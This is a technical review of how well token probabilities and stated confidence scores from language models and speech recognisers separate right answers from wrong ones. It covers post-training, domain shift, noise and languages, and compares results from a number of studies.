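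### Before and after post-training

Kadavath and colleagues found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that large base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) showed that the model's expected calibration error (ECE) on a subset of the MMLU exam questions rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after it. Müller, Popovič and colleagues point out in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) that OpenAI did not analyse how the distribution of the scores had changed.

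Plaut and colleagues combine their results with those from 2022 and infer that post-training distorts the information about uncertainty but does not erase it. This fits the theoretical prediction for familiar material. However, they tested no base models themselves, so their evidence about models before post-training is indirect.

Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, tested base and post-trained Qwen and Olmo models of up to 8 billion parameters. They measured how strongly the log of the sequence likelihood correlated with correctness on six benchmarks. The correlation was mostly positive in post-trained models. It varied more in base models, and on IFEval, which checks whether a reply follows formatting instructions, it was consistently negative and often strongly so. One explanation they offer is that base models have trouble distinguishing likely continuations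 that follow the instruction from those that don't. So although post-training usually harms calibration, it may improve how well likelihood ranks correct answers above incorrect ones on tasks that the base model has had little training on.

### Likely answers and right answers

The correlation was strongest on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and tended to be higher where the model was more accurate, much as in the multiple-choice tests. Zenn and Geiping sorted the answers into ten bins and correlated the bin averages, which removes most of the scatter among individual answers. The near-perfect correlation on MATH500 therefore does not mean that likelihood predicts almost perfectly whether a single answer is correct.

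The link between sequence likelihood and correctness mostly disappeared among several answers to the same question, with a positive correlation for some questions and a negative one for others. A plausible reason is that likelihood largely measures how hard the question is. Hard problems tend to need longer solutions with more doubtful steps, and both lower the product of the token probabilities. Ten attempts at one problem share the same difficulty, so likelihood helps little in telling which are correct. An operator could use likelihood to decide which questions to pass to a person, but would have much less reason to trust it when picking the best of ten attempts.

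Deliberately raising the likelihood of a model's outputs does not reliably make them more accurate. Zenn and Geiping took eight methods for picking tokens and varied their settings, such as how strongly they favour the likeliest tokens. Nearly every change that made the outputs more concentrated also made them more likely, but accuracy fell about as often as it rose.

Results differed somewhat by method. In their ICML 2026 abstract, Zenn and Geiping single out two methods that search for the most likely output. Beam search keeps several partial outputs at each step, and best-of-N draws N complete outputs and returns the likeliest. Both often produced likelier but less accurate answers than ordinary sampling with a strong preference for likely tokens. Power sampling often produced answers that were both likelier and more accurate than that baseline's. It raises the probability of each complete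 output to a power and rescales, so with a power of 2, outputs with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would have 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. This favours likely answers without always taking the likeliest. But the full results show no pattern that holds across all the models and benchmarks.

### Answers that follow written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can score either the tokens of the final answer or those of the whole response. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, compared the two using five open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of school mathematics problems.

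Qwen3-4B-Instruct almost always gave its answer tokens probabilities close to 1. It got 6.2% of GSM8K problems wrong, and the ECE of its average answer-token probability was 0.062. On the harder GSMHard, it got 29.9% wrong and the ECE was 0.298. A model with the same error rates that gave every answer a confidence of 1 would have practically the same ECEs.

When a model writes out its reasoning before its answer, a high probability on the answer token means only that the answer agrees with the reasoning, which may itself be wrong. For example, if the reasoning ends with "17 × 6 = 92, so the answer is", the most likely next token is 92, although the product is 102.

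Averaging the token probabilities over the whole response gave a lower ECE in all fifteen model-dataset pairs. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, ECE was 0.053 instead of 0.166. Part of that gain could come from the average being lower, since almost any reduction improves the calibration of an overconfident score. But Ma and colleagues also plotted the running average, which started at about the same level for right and wrong solutions, then tended to rise in the right ones and fall in the wrong ones. The differences at single tokens were small but added up over the solution.

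GSMHard also tests shifted inputs, since it consists of GSM8K problems with the numbers replaced by larger, less common ones. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82.4% on GSM8K to 35.0% on GSMHard. The ECE of its whole-response average rose from 0.053 to 0.457, and that of its answer tokens from 0.166 to 0.622. If the model was overconfident at every level, these figures imply that its average answer-token confidence fell only from 0.99 to 0.97 while its accuracy fell by 47 points. Asking the model afterwards whether its answer was true, and comparing the probabilities of "True" and "False", gave a lower ECE on GSMHard, but at 0.333 it was still large.

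### How the protocol can change the winner

A model can also state its confidence, and researchers disagree about whether that works better than token probability. Part of the disagreement comes from how they measure the two. In the earlier experiment where Kim and Kang scored fixed answers under different prompts, the models had also stated a probability between 0 and 1 for each answer. This stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702, compared with 0.568 for token probability after a bare question and 0.757 for token probability after the prompt that had produced the answer.

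In 8 of the 20 pairings of model and dataset, the winner by AUROC changed between the two prompts by more than sampling error could explain. The winner by ECE also changed in 8 pairings.

Most of this effect came from the instruction in the prompt. Telling the model to give only a short guess was enough to put token probability slightly ahead. One likely reason is that a chat model usually answers a bare question in a full sentence, so "Paris" alone is an improbable reply even if the model would certainly have named Paris. With multiple-choice questions, where every version of the prompt asked for a letter, the difference in AUROC changed by only 0.043 on average, and the prompt never changed which method scored higher. Plaut and colleagues' multiple-choice results should therefore be less sensitive to this problem than tests with free answers.

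The grading rule also affects ECE. After a bare question, the token scores were mostly too low and the stated confidences were too high. Stricter grading lowers the measured accuracy, which brings it closer to the token scores and further from the stated confidences. Requiring an exact match with the reference answer moved the ECE comparison by 0.181 in favour of token probability. Under the prompt that had produced the answers, both scores were too high, and the same change moved the comparison by only 0.005.

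Kim and Kang conclude that no prompt is neutral. They recommend reading the score under the prompt that is actually used. They also recommend reporting that prompt, the grading rule and the method for combining token probabilities, and giving an AUROC with every ECE.

### Early tests under domain shift

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, studied a model trained on questions about Wikipedia passages. They tested it on a mixture of such questions and questions from other sources, and it had to decline the ones it would get wrong. With a threshold on its softmax probability, the model could answer 48% of the questions at 80% accuracy. It was overconfident on the unfamiliar questions. A small separate classifier, trained to predict errors partly on unfamiliar data from yet another source, raised the share to 56% at the same accuracy.

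On a mixture like this, overconfidence on one group causes ranking errors. For example, right answers to familiar questions might score 0.80 and wrong ones 0.60, while right answers to unfamiliar questions score 0.95 and wrong ones 0.90. The ranking is perfect within each group, but if the mixture has equal numbers of all four kinds of answer, its AUROC is 0.75, because the unfamiliar wrong answers outrank the familiar right ones. No single threshold can accept all the right answers and reject all the wrong ones.

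Ren and colleagues (2023) examined summarisation and translation in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*. Perplexity was an unreliable sign that an input was unfamiliar. A distance computed from the model's internal representations was more reliable, and combining it with perplexity helped to select good outputs.

In both studies the models had learned one task from a known dataset, so the researchers could be fairly confident which inputs were new. Most later tests, on chat models, have had to use a change of subject, language or difficulty as a substitute for inputs known to be new.

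### Medical questions in English and Arabic

Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, tested two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Jais (a version of Llama 2 adapted to Arabic), on 2,816 English and 4,927 Arabic medical exam questions. The confidence score was the probability of the chosen letter among the valid options.

Qwen had a confidence above 0.99 on 68.9% of the English questions and answered 65.6% of those correctly. On the Arabic questions, its confidence was above 0.99 on 54.6%, and it answered 52.0% of those correctly. If its confidence had been well calibrated, fewer than 1% of these answers would have been wrong, rather than 34.4% in English and 48.0% in Arabic.

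| Model and questions | Accuracy | Mean confidence | AUROC | ECE | Fitted temperature | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 0.561 | 0.948 | 0.734 | 0.388 | 8.7 | 0.068 |
| Qwen, Arabic | 0.430 | 0.916 | 0.646 | 0.487 | 10.9 | 0.035 |
| Jais, English | 0.369 | 0.611 | 0.600 | 0.244 | 3.4 | 0.042 |
| Jais, Arabic | 0.308 | 0.618 | 0.579 | 0.308 | 5.7 | 0.042 |

Qwen's ranking was still useful in English. Mariya ordered the questions by the gap between the log-scores of the two best options, which keeps growing even when the probability is too close to 1 for differences to be easily seen. The error rate was 9.8% on the 20% of questions with the largest gaps, compared with 43.9% overall.

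The ranking was weaker and the calibration worse in Arabic. A shift away from the training data would produce this result, but the two sets of questions also differ in subject, level and number of options, and Mariya does not attribute the difference to language. The Arabic questions may just be harder, since Jais did no better on them than on the English ones despite its adaptation to Arabic. However, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), whom Mariya cites, found clear miscalibration in languages with little training data and in languages very different from English, which suggests that language does affect calibration.

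### What one fitted temperature repairs

The last two columns of the table show the effect of temperature scaling, which divides all raw scores by a constant T. T is usually the value that gives the lowest log loss on labelled examples. If four options have scores of 8, 2, 1 and 0, the probability of the highest-scoring option is 0.996 at T = 1 and 0.43 at T = 8.7, the value fitted to Qwen in English. Scaling doesn't change the order of the options, so the model gives the same answers.

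Dividing the scores by T hardly changes the order of the questions by confidence either. With two options the order cannot change, because confidence depends only on the gap between the two scores, and dividing by T keeps larger gaps larger. With more options, a few questions can change places. Suppose one question has other options 2, 20 and 20 points below the best one, and another has three that are all 3.2 points below. At T = 1 their confidences are 0.881 and 0.891, but at T = 8 they are 0.51 and 0.33, so the order is reversed. Mariya's AUROC uses the gap between the top two options, so temperature cannot affect it.

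A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence barely separates right answers from wrong ones, as Jais did after scaling. On the Arabic test questions, 98% of its scaled confidences fell into two bins centred near 0.27 and 0.35, fairly close to its overall accuracy, which made it much like Model B. Its ECE fell to 0.042, but its AUROC was still 0.579.

The correction also requires labelled examples similar to the test questions. Mariya fitted a separate temperature for each language on half of that language's questions, so the Arabic result does not show that an English temperature would work in Arabic. Qwen needed a higher temperature in Arabic than in English, so the English one would probably have corrected too little.

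Ma and colleagues tested such transfers on the answer tokens, using temperature scaling and isotonic regression, which fits a flexible rising curve from confidence to accuracy. For Llama-3.1-8B, a curve fitted on GSM8K lowered the ECE on GSMHard by 0.209, to about 0.4, while a curve fitted on GSMHard itself lowered it to 0.064. The GSMHard curve raised the ECE on GSM8K by 0.189. A correction learned on easy problems helps on hard ones but is too mild, and one learned on hard problems can push the confidence on easy ones far too low.

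A correction fitted to one model could fail on another, even on the same questions. Applying the curve fitted to Qwen3-4B-Instruct on GSM8K to Llama raised Llama's ECE on that dataset by 0.458. But 50 labelled examples from the target dataset were often enough for a large improvement. Operators who know that the inputs have changed can therefore fix much of the miscalibration with a small labelled sample. If they don't know, they may apply a correction that makes it worse.

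### Confidence written as digits

Two studies from 2026 trained models to state a confidence after answering, then tested them on new subjects. They report AUROC on both familiar and shifted questions, but for a different quantity from the answer probability discussed so far. If a model writes "Paris, confidence 0.9", the probability of the answer is the probability of the token "Paris", which is separate from the probability of the digit 9.

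Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, report a score they call token probability. They take the probabilities of the ten digits that could follow "0." in the stated confidence, let each digit stand for the middle of its interval, and average these midpoints, weighted by probability. If 9 has a probability of 0.6 and 8 has 0.4, the score is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.91. Its AUROC was close to that of the confidence as written (0.836 against 0.824 on familiar subjects, without their added training stage), so using the digit probabilities added little.

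Wang and colleagues started from RLCR, an existing reinforcement learning method that gives one point for a right answer and subtracts the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome. A wrong answer therefore scores −0.81 if the stated confidence is 0.9 and −0.01 if it is 0.1. Before this training, models nearly always state high confidence. Fewer than 5% of the responses they sampled had a confidence below 0.5, so the training has few low values to reward. Their remedy, CalibSFT, first trains the model on examples with confidences spread over the whole range.

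*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to state its confidence twice. The first statement, made before any reasoning, is trained to match the share of the model's attempts at that question that succeed. The second, made after the answer, is trained to match whether that answer is right. The paper reports results for the second statement. Both studies trained their models on mathematics.

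| Training and score | AUROC, mathematics | AUROC, new subjects | ECE, mathematics | ECE, new subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR, digit probabilities | 0.836 | 0.697 | 0.150 | 0.305 |
| CalibSFT then RLCR, digit probabilities | 0.877 | 0.715 | 0.101 | 0.193 |
| CALIBER 7B, stated | 0.806 | GPQA 0.585, TriviaQA 0.809, SimpleQA 0.669 | 0.028 | GPQA 0.093, TriviaQA 0.082, SimpleQA 0.296 |
| CALIBER 30B, stated | 0.797 | GPQA 0.731, TriviaQA 0.857, SimpleQA 0.673 | 0.022 | GPQA 0.025, TriviaQA 0.111, SimpleQA 0.399 |

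Calibration was worse on the new subjects in every row, though only slightly for the larger CALIBER model on GPQA's graduate science questions. The effect on ranking was less consistent. Wang and colleagues' AUROC fell by 0.14 to 0.16, averaged over eight new question sets. CALIBER's AUROC held up on TriviaQA but fell on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions of which both models got only about 5% right. These AUROCs compare answers within each question set, so a difference in confidence between familiar and unfamiliar sets cannot inflate them.

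Here, "new" means new to the confidence training. TriviaQA has been public since 2017, and the models had probably seen many of its facts before they were trained to state a confidence. The tests show how well that training carries over to other subjects, which is a narrower question than how a model behaves on facts it has never seen.

Wang and colleagues also show that calibration can improve under distribution shift while discrimination worsens. On the new subjects, CalibSFT without reinforcement learning lowered the ECE of the stated confidence from 0.469 to 0.255, but the AUROC also fell, from 0.657 to 0.612.

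The signal that remained in token probability was of limited practical use. For five training methods, Wang and colleagues looked for a threshold that would keep errors on the new subjects below 20% with a statistical guarantee. With all five, the model could not answer any questions and still meet that guarantee. With CalibSFT added, it could answer between 17% and 23% of the questions, while a perfect ranking would have let it answer 54.5%.

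### Rare facts

*Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026) scored each answer by the average log-probability of its tokens. It tested six Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on 700 short factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, which includes many little-known subjects. The AUROC ranged from 0.725 to 0.858. It rose with size among the Llama models, but the largest Qwen model had the lowest value of the Qwen models.

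Errors were concentrated on rare subjects. Llama-3.1-8B got 89% of answers wrong in the least popular quarter of subjects and 32% in the most popular. This makes the AUROC hard to interpret, because it covers popular and rare subjects together. If a test had two equal groups of questions with these error rates, a score that was high for every popular subject and low for every rare one would have an AUROC of about 0.80, even though it could not tell right answers from wrong ones within either group. Llama-3.1-8B's AUROC was 0.858. Some of that may well reflect real discrimination among rare facts, but only an AUROC for the rare subjects alone could show how much. Questions about events after the end of a model's training data would be a cleaner test still, since the data could not contain the answers.

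The pooled ranking is useful for deciding when a model should answer. Asaria and colleagues fine-tuned each model to reply "I'm not sure" to the questions on which its original confidence was lowest. Llama-3.1-8B then answered 38% of the questions and got 16.4% of those wrong, compared with 44.5% when it answered every question. A version trained with labels for right and wrong answers got 14.9% of the questions it answered wrong. The researchers could not detect a difference between the two versions in any of the six models.

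Confident errors were the main failure. Asaria and colleagues report that 36% of all items were wrong answers given with too much confidence for the method to flag. That figure seems to belong to a lenient threshold. At the stricter thresholds in their main comparison, the models answered between 8% and 38% of the questions, and wrong answers made up at most about 7% of the whole set. A strict threshold therefore removes most of the confident errors, but it also makes the models decline most of the questions, including some they would have answered correctly. The remaining errors are compatible with the theory that limited memory leads models to assign some falsehoods the same confidence as facts. They could equally be popular misconceptions that the models copied from training text.

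## Speech recognition with changed domains and added noise

In tests on written questions, graders may disagree about an answer phrased in unexpected words, and researchers often cannot tell whether a question is new to the model. Speech recognition largely avoids both problems. Each test recording comes with a reference transcript, so a program can mark every word of the output as right or wrong. Researchers can also train a recogniser only on audiobooks and test it on telephone calls, or add a measured amount of noise to a recording without changing its correct transcript.

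To calculate the word error rate, a program lines up the recogniser's output with the reference using as few changes as possible. If the reference is "the ship sailed at noon on Friday" and the recogniser writes "well the sheep sailed at noon Friday", the output has one inserted word ("well"), one substituted word ("sheep") and one missing word ("on"). The word error rate is the number of these errors divided by the number of words in the reference, here 3/7, or 43%. A low probability could flag "well" and "sheep", but the missing "on" has no probability. *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann, 2025) therefore leaves 7,489 missing words out of its evaluation.

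A word often consists of several tokens, so researchers also have to turn several probabilities into one score. Oneață, Caranica and colleagues (2021), in *An Evaluation of Word-Level Confidence Estimation for End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition*, compared the sum of the log-probabilities (which ranks words in the same order as the product of the probabilities), the minimum and the average. The average did significantly worse than the other two. Words with more tokens were wrong more often, and an average doesn't account for the number of tokens. *Pisets* (2026), which describes a system for transcribing lectures and interviews, reports the same result for Whisper.

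On ordinary recordings, confidence scores are only moderately good at finding errors. Kuhn and colleagues ran nine recognisers, eight of them commercial services, on 90 three-minute English recordings. The AUROC for single words ranged from 0.68 to 0.87, with Whisper at 0.83. The commercial scores may not be plain token probabilities. Even when the best threshold for each transcript was chosen using the reference, the scores missed about half the errors, and about half the words they flagged had been transcribed correctly.

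In a second experiment, 36 people corrected German transcripts from Whisper while the audio played. They reduced the word error rate by 47% without underlining, by 48% when the interface underlined the words with the lowest confidence, and by 45% when it underlined more words.

### From audiobooks to telephone calls

*Improving Confidence Estimation on Out-of-Domain Data for End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tests a recogniser trained only on audiobooks, first on 57,700 hours without transcripts and then on 100 hours with them. The system is old, but its training data are known, so talks and telephone calls were certainly a change of domain. The table gives its word error rates and the equal error rate (EER) of two confidence scores: the softmax probability and the output of a separately trained network.

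| Test speech | Word error rate | Word EER, softmax | Word EER, trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks, clean | 2.7% | 21.59% | 16.40% |
| Audiobooks, harder | 4.9% | 19.93% | 15.39% |
| TED talks | 9.4% | 24.07% | 18.28% |
| Telephone calls | 28.3% | 20.15% | 18.59% |

The recogniser made ten times as many errors on telephone calls as on clean audiobooks, but its softmax probability separated right words from wrong ones about equally well on both.

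Accepted words are still less reliable on telephone calls, because errors are much more common there. If we treat the word error rate as the share of wrong words, about 0.8% of the words accepted at the EER threshold are wrong for clean audiobooks, compared with about 9% for telephone calls.

### Whole sentences and the base rate

In the same experiment, softmax confidence seems to be much worse at identifying correct whole sentences in talks than in clean audiobooks. Li and colleagues measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which fell from 77.63% on the audiobooks to 33.57% on the talks. The curve plots precision against recall as the confidence threshold for accepting a sentence changes. Precision is the share of accepted sentences that are entirely right, and recall is the share of entirely right sentences that are accepted.

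Unlike the AUROC, this area depends on the overall share of correct sentences. With a random score, accepted sentences would be correct as often as any others, so the area would equal that share, which was 68.6% for clean audiobooks and 27.9% for talks.

The precision of an informative score also depends on the share of sentences that are correct. Suppose a threshold accepts 80% of correct sentences and 40% of incorrect ones. If 70% of all sentences are correct, then 82% of the accepted ones are correct. If only 30% are correct, the precision drops to 46%, although the score separates correct from incorrect sentences equally well in both cases.

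| Test speech | Sentences right (chance level) | Area, softmax | Points above chance | EER, softmax | Area, trained network | EER, trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks, clean | 68.6% | 77.63% | 9.0 | 41.97% | 91.68% | 21.53% |
| Audiobooks, harder | 54.8% | 67.84% | 13.0 | 38.63% | 88.05% | 18.43% |
| TED talks | 27.9% | 33.57% | 5.7 | 47.66% | 71.24% | 23.17% |
| Telephone calls | 17.3% | 34.91% | 17.6 | 36.59% | 52.31% | 28.35% |

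The area under the curve for softmax fell by 44 points between clean audiobooks and talks, while the chance level fell by 41. Some of the loss is real, because a lower chance level leaves more room to improve on chance and softmax used less of that room. It covered 29% of the distance from chance to a perfect score on the audiobooks, 8% on the talks and 21% on the telephone calls. This correction is rough, since the shape of the curve also depends on the share of correctly transcribed sentences.

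The EERs don't depend on that share. By this measure, softmax probability was a poor indicator of whether a whole sentence was transcribed correctly, even on audiobooks. It was close to chance on talks and did best on telephone calls, the speech least like the training data. Perhaps telephone calls mix many short, easy replies with long and broken sentences, which would make correct and incorrect transcripts easier to rank. Li and colleagues don't examine this.

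Oneață and colleagues' results for single words show that the base rate of errors can push two measures of the same score in opposite directions. Their recogniser, also trained on audiobooks, had word error rates of 2.7% on clean audiobooks and 28.6% on Common Voice, a collection of short sentences that volunteers read aloud. The precision-recall area for finding right words fell from 99.2% to 77.7%, while the area for finding wrong words rose from 21.6% to 49.0%. A reader who saw only the first change could conclude that the score had become much worse, and one who saw only the second that it had become much better.

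The AUROC was 0.824 on clean audiobooks, 0.818 on harder ones, 0.800 on talks and 0.648 on Common Voice, so the scores were much worse at separating right words from wrong ones on the last set. If the scores of right and wrong words followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.648 would correspond to an EER of about 39%. Li and colleagues' EER on telephone calls was about 20% at almost the same word error rate. The recognisers and recordings differ, but evidently the number of errors alone does not determine how easy they are to find.

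### Networks trained to predict errors

The trained network in the tables is a confidence module, a small network that uses the recogniser's internal signals to predict whether each token is correct. Li and colleagues gave theirs the recogniser's internal state at each token, a summary of the audio it was using there, and the distribution over possible tokens. To create training examples, they masked parts of the recogniser's own training recordings, had it transcribe them, and compared the results with the reference transcripts. Without masking, the recogniser would make few errors on these recordings. They also trained a second version that combines the signals into a single score for a whole sentence. This version can learn to detect missing words, which token probabilities cannot flag.

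The modules outperformed softmax in every domain, but their advantage was smallest on the data furthest from the training domain. For single words, they lowered the EER by a relative 24% on both clean audiobooks and talks, but by only 8% on telephone calls. For sentences, the relative reductions were 49% on audiobooks, 51% on talks and 23% on calls. The modules were trained only on errors from audiobooks, so the domain shift affects them too.

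Li and colleagues fixed much of this without human transcripts of the new speech. They had the recogniser transcribe recordings from the new domain and treated these transcripts as correct. It then transcribed distorted versions of the same recordings, and they labelled each disagreement as an error. They also gave the module probabilities from a language model trained on text from the new domain. With both additions, the EER for words fell from 18.28% to 16.08% on talks and from 18.59% to 14.79% on telephone calls. The EER for sentences fell from 23.17% to 19.21% on talks and from 28.35% to 22.77% on calls.

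On talks, nearly all of the gain for words came from the automatic transcripts. Training on them alone gave an EER of 16.41%, while using the language model alone made the EER slightly worse. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method breaks down when the new speech is so unfamiliar that the automatic transcripts are mostly wrong, because the module then learns from bad labels.

Sentence scores are useful for choosing which automatic transcripts to keep without checking. Of all telephone sentences, 82.7% contained an error. Among the 200 sentences with the highest confidence, the share was 57.5% with softmax scores, 23.0% with the confidence module, and 17.0% with the repaired module. Softmax was therefore better than picking at random, but the transcripts it selected probably still had too many errors to keep unchecked.

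A speech recogniser can become more accurate without its confidence scores improving. When Li and colleagues added unlabelled telephone speech to the recogniser's early training, its word error rate on telephone calls fell from 28.3% to 24.2%, but the equal error rate (EER) of the original confidence module rose slightly, from 18.59% to 19.00%, possibly because the extra training removed mainly the errors that were easiest to detect.

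### What the search for a transcript adds

Recognisers often use beam search, so the final transcript can contain a token that was not the most probable one at its step. A token ranked second can have a probability of at most 0.5, and one ranked fifth at most 0.2, even if later words make it the right choice. Jia and Van hamme (2026), in *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR*, point out that these correct lower-ranked tokens receive too little confidence, while many top-ranked tokens receive too much. A single temperature cannot correct both errors, because it moves all confidences in the same direction.

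The module uses only eight numbers for each token: its score, its rank, the total scores of the tokens before and after it, and the four highest scores at that step. It has about 600 parameters and needs nothing from inside the recogniser, so it works with several recogniser designs.

Jia and Van hamme trained a recogniser on 360 hours of audiobooks and tested it on audiobooks and on Common Voice. They used only speakers with a US accent, so accent is unlikely to explain the results. The word error rate was 4.6% on audiobooks and 45.8% on Common Voice. Before testing the recogniser on noisy and conversational speech, they trained it further on speech of the same kind. The noisy set, Libri-Adapt, consists of audiobook sentences recorded with various microphones and background noises. The conversational set, CHiME-6, contains recordings of dinner parties.

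| Test speech | Recogniser trained on this kind of speech? | Word AUROC, softmax | Word ECE, softmax | Word ECE, module trained on this kind of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks | yes | 0.931 | 1.67% | 0.35% |
| Common Voice | no | 0.792 | 23.84% | 2.27% |
| Libri-Adapt (noise) | yes, by adaptation | 0.926 | 2.54% | 0.64% |
| CHiME-6 (dinner parties) | yes, by adaptation | 0.828 | 10.79% | 3.42% |

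On Common Voice, the only unfamiliar dataset, the probabilities ranked words less accurately than on the other sets, but they could still show which words to check first. They were so poorly calibrated that using the overall accuracy as the confidence for every word would have given a lower log loss, and so a better estimate of the chance that a word was right.

Jia and Van hamme's module, like Li and colleagues', transferred poorly to a new domain. When trained on audiobooks and used on Common Voice, it lowered the ECE for words only from 23.84% to 18.62%, and its AUROC was slightly lower than softmax's. Training the module on 20,000 Common Voice recordings, with the recogniser unchanged, raised the AUROC to 0.891 and lowered the ECE to 2.27%. This required reference transcripts from the new domain, unlike the repair with automatic transcripts.

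The results on noise say little about unfamiliar noise, because the recogniser had already adapted to it. They do suggest that noise need not ruin token probabilities once it is part of the training data, as the softmax scores on Libri-Adapt were almost as good as on clean audiobooks. Adaptation was less effective for the dinner parties, where people speak spontaneously and in background noise. (The token-level softmax figures for Libri-Adapt include an ECE of 95%. This looks like a mistake, because the much better word scores are averages of the same token probabilities.)

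### Whisper in rising noise

Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, tested a medium-sized English version of the recogniser Whisper, which had not been adapted to their noise. They used 400 sentences from a hearing test, each at 29 levels of noise. The noise had the average spectrum and rhythm of speech but contained no words. The speech-to-noise ratio ranged from +10 decibels (the speech has ten times the power of the noise) to −18 decibels (the noise has about 63 times the power of the speech).

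Whisper's word error rate began to rise quickly below 0 decibels, but its calibration deteriorated sharply only somewhere between −5 and −10 decibels. Between those points, Whisper made more errors, but its confidence fell roughly to match. This is better than the theory of far-away inputs suggests, although Whisper's very large training set may well have contained similar noise.

The table shows the ECE and the share of all tokens that were wrong but had a probability of at least 0.7, before and after a correction that Huo and colleagues propose.

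| Speech level relative to noise (dB) | ECE before | ECE after | Confident errors before | Confident errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 to +10 | 0.041 | 0.034 | 5.0% | 3.9% |
| 0 to +5 | 0.036 | 0.046 | 5.0% | 3.9% |
| −5 to 0 | 0.038 | 0.076 | 5.1% | 3.8% |
| −10 to −5 | 0.057 | 0.052 | 8.1% | 5.4% |
| −15 to −10 | 0.112 | 0.061 | 12.7% | 7.6% |
| −18 to −15 | 0.240 | 0.135 | 22.4% | 10.2% |

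Across the range from −5 to −18 decibels, 11.1% of tokens were confident errors. At the worst levels the share was twice as high, and the probabilities again had a higher log loss than a constant confidence would have. This may be partly because the recogniser predicts each token from the preceding words as well as the sound. If noise hides a word, the context can still make a wrong word very probable.

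In mild noise, the probabilities were well calibrated but did not discriminate well between correct and incorrect outputs. The EER was already about 25% at the mildest noise levels and averaged 28.8% from −5 to −18 decibels. It changed much less than the ECE, so heavy noise harmed calibration more than discrimination.

These figures exclude some of the worst outputs because Huo and colleagues removed obvious hallucinations before the analysis. They identified these by a low average log-probability, a high probability that the recording contained no speech, or an unusual compression ratio (a sign of repetitive text). This could affect the results in either direction, since removing fluent but invented text makes Whisper look better, but the first criterion also removes errors that a low token probability would have caught.

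The proposed correction applies temperature scaling only to tokens that a small network flags as overconfident. The network uses each token's probability, identity and position, the competing tokens, and a summary of the first three seconds of audio. A second network sets a temperature above 1 for the flagged tokens, which lowers their confidence. From −5 to −18 decibels, this correction cut the ECE from 0.086 to 0.036. Using a single temperature for each noise level cut it only to 0.082, even though that method requires knowing the noise level.

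The correction lowered the EER only from 28.8% to 27.8%, so it made the probabilities better calibrated without making errors much easier to find. In moderate noise, between −5 and 0 decibels, it doubled the ECE, because the networks had learned only from heavy noise and lowered confidences that were already about right. The networks were trained and tested with the same artificial noise, so the gains may be smaller in a real street or kitchen, where the noise changes from moment to moment.

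### Languages, accents and children

Speech in a language with few hours of training data is a milder form of unfamiliar input. In *Beyond WER*, Liang, Ballier and colleagues (2025) ran a large version of Whisper on about ten minutes of Common Voice speech in each of 20 languages. Whisper's training data included 13,344 hours of German but only 21 hours of Basque. Languages with fewer training hours tended to have a lower average probability for the chosen tokens and a higher word error rate.

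Average confidence was therefore lower where error rates were higher. But an average over a whole language does not show whether wrong words within it score lower than right ones. Liang and colleagues also left out the languages that would have been the hardest test of Whisper's confidence, those with word error rates above 60%. Whisper often misidentified these languages, which include Uzbek and Swahili.

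Average confidence is useful for comparing whole recordings. In *Swiss Parliaments Corpus Re-Imagined (SPC_R)* (2025), Whisper's average confidence on ten long Swiss German recordings rose almost linearly with transcript quality. In Kuhn and colleagues' English test, recordings with higher average confidence also had fewer errors, with correlations between −0.42 and −0.88 depending on the recogniser. An operator can use these averages to decide which recordings to transcribe again, even if single-word scores are too unreliable to show where the errors are.

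The evidence on accents is better for errors than for confidence. *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (2026) compares recent recognisers on 129 hours of role-played calls in fourteen English accents. Error rates varied widely, and even recognisers with low average error rates had a large gap between their best and worst accents. The comparison covers only error rates, so it cannot show whether confidence falls for the speakers with the highest error rates.

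Pronunciation can also lower a token's probability without causing an error. *Whisper for L2 speech scoring* proposes low Whisper probabilities as a sign that a learner of English has mispronounced a word. If the recogniser still writes the intended word, treating the low probability as a sign of a transcription error would flag a correct word.

Children's speech combines unusual voices, reading mistakes and often classroom noise. In *Transcribing Children's Speech*, Lathouwers, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested nine recognisers on two Dutch collections. The best one, a version of Whisper trained further on children's speech, had a word error rate of 5.54% on quiet recordings and 70.37% on noisier recordings of children still learning to read. Rumberg and colleagues found in 2023 that token probabilities from wav2vec2, a recogniser with a different design from Whisper's, were good at identifying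 errors in children's speech. Lathouwers and colleagues doubted that such scores would carry over to highly variable and noisy speech, so they used a check from outside the recogniser instead.

One study of children reading aloud accepted a transcript only if it exactly matched the text the child was supposed to read. This check selected 42.0% of the quiet recordings and 18.1% of the noisy ones, and at least 98.3% of the selected transcripts were correct. It cannot be used for conversation, where no such text exists. For such speech, Lathouwers, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Utterance-Level Methods for Identifying Reliable ASR-Output for Child Speech*, accepted a transcript only if two versions of Whisper produced identical words and a language model flagged nothing odd in them. Comparing the two versions is similar to how Malinin and Gales used disagreement between models as a sign of knowledge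 uncertainty. In Dutch conversations, 40.5% of the utterances passed, and 2.6% of those contained an error, compared with 24.7% of all utterances from the better of the two recognisers. Neither study tested token probability on the same recordings, so it is unknown whether a threshold on it would have done as well using only one model.

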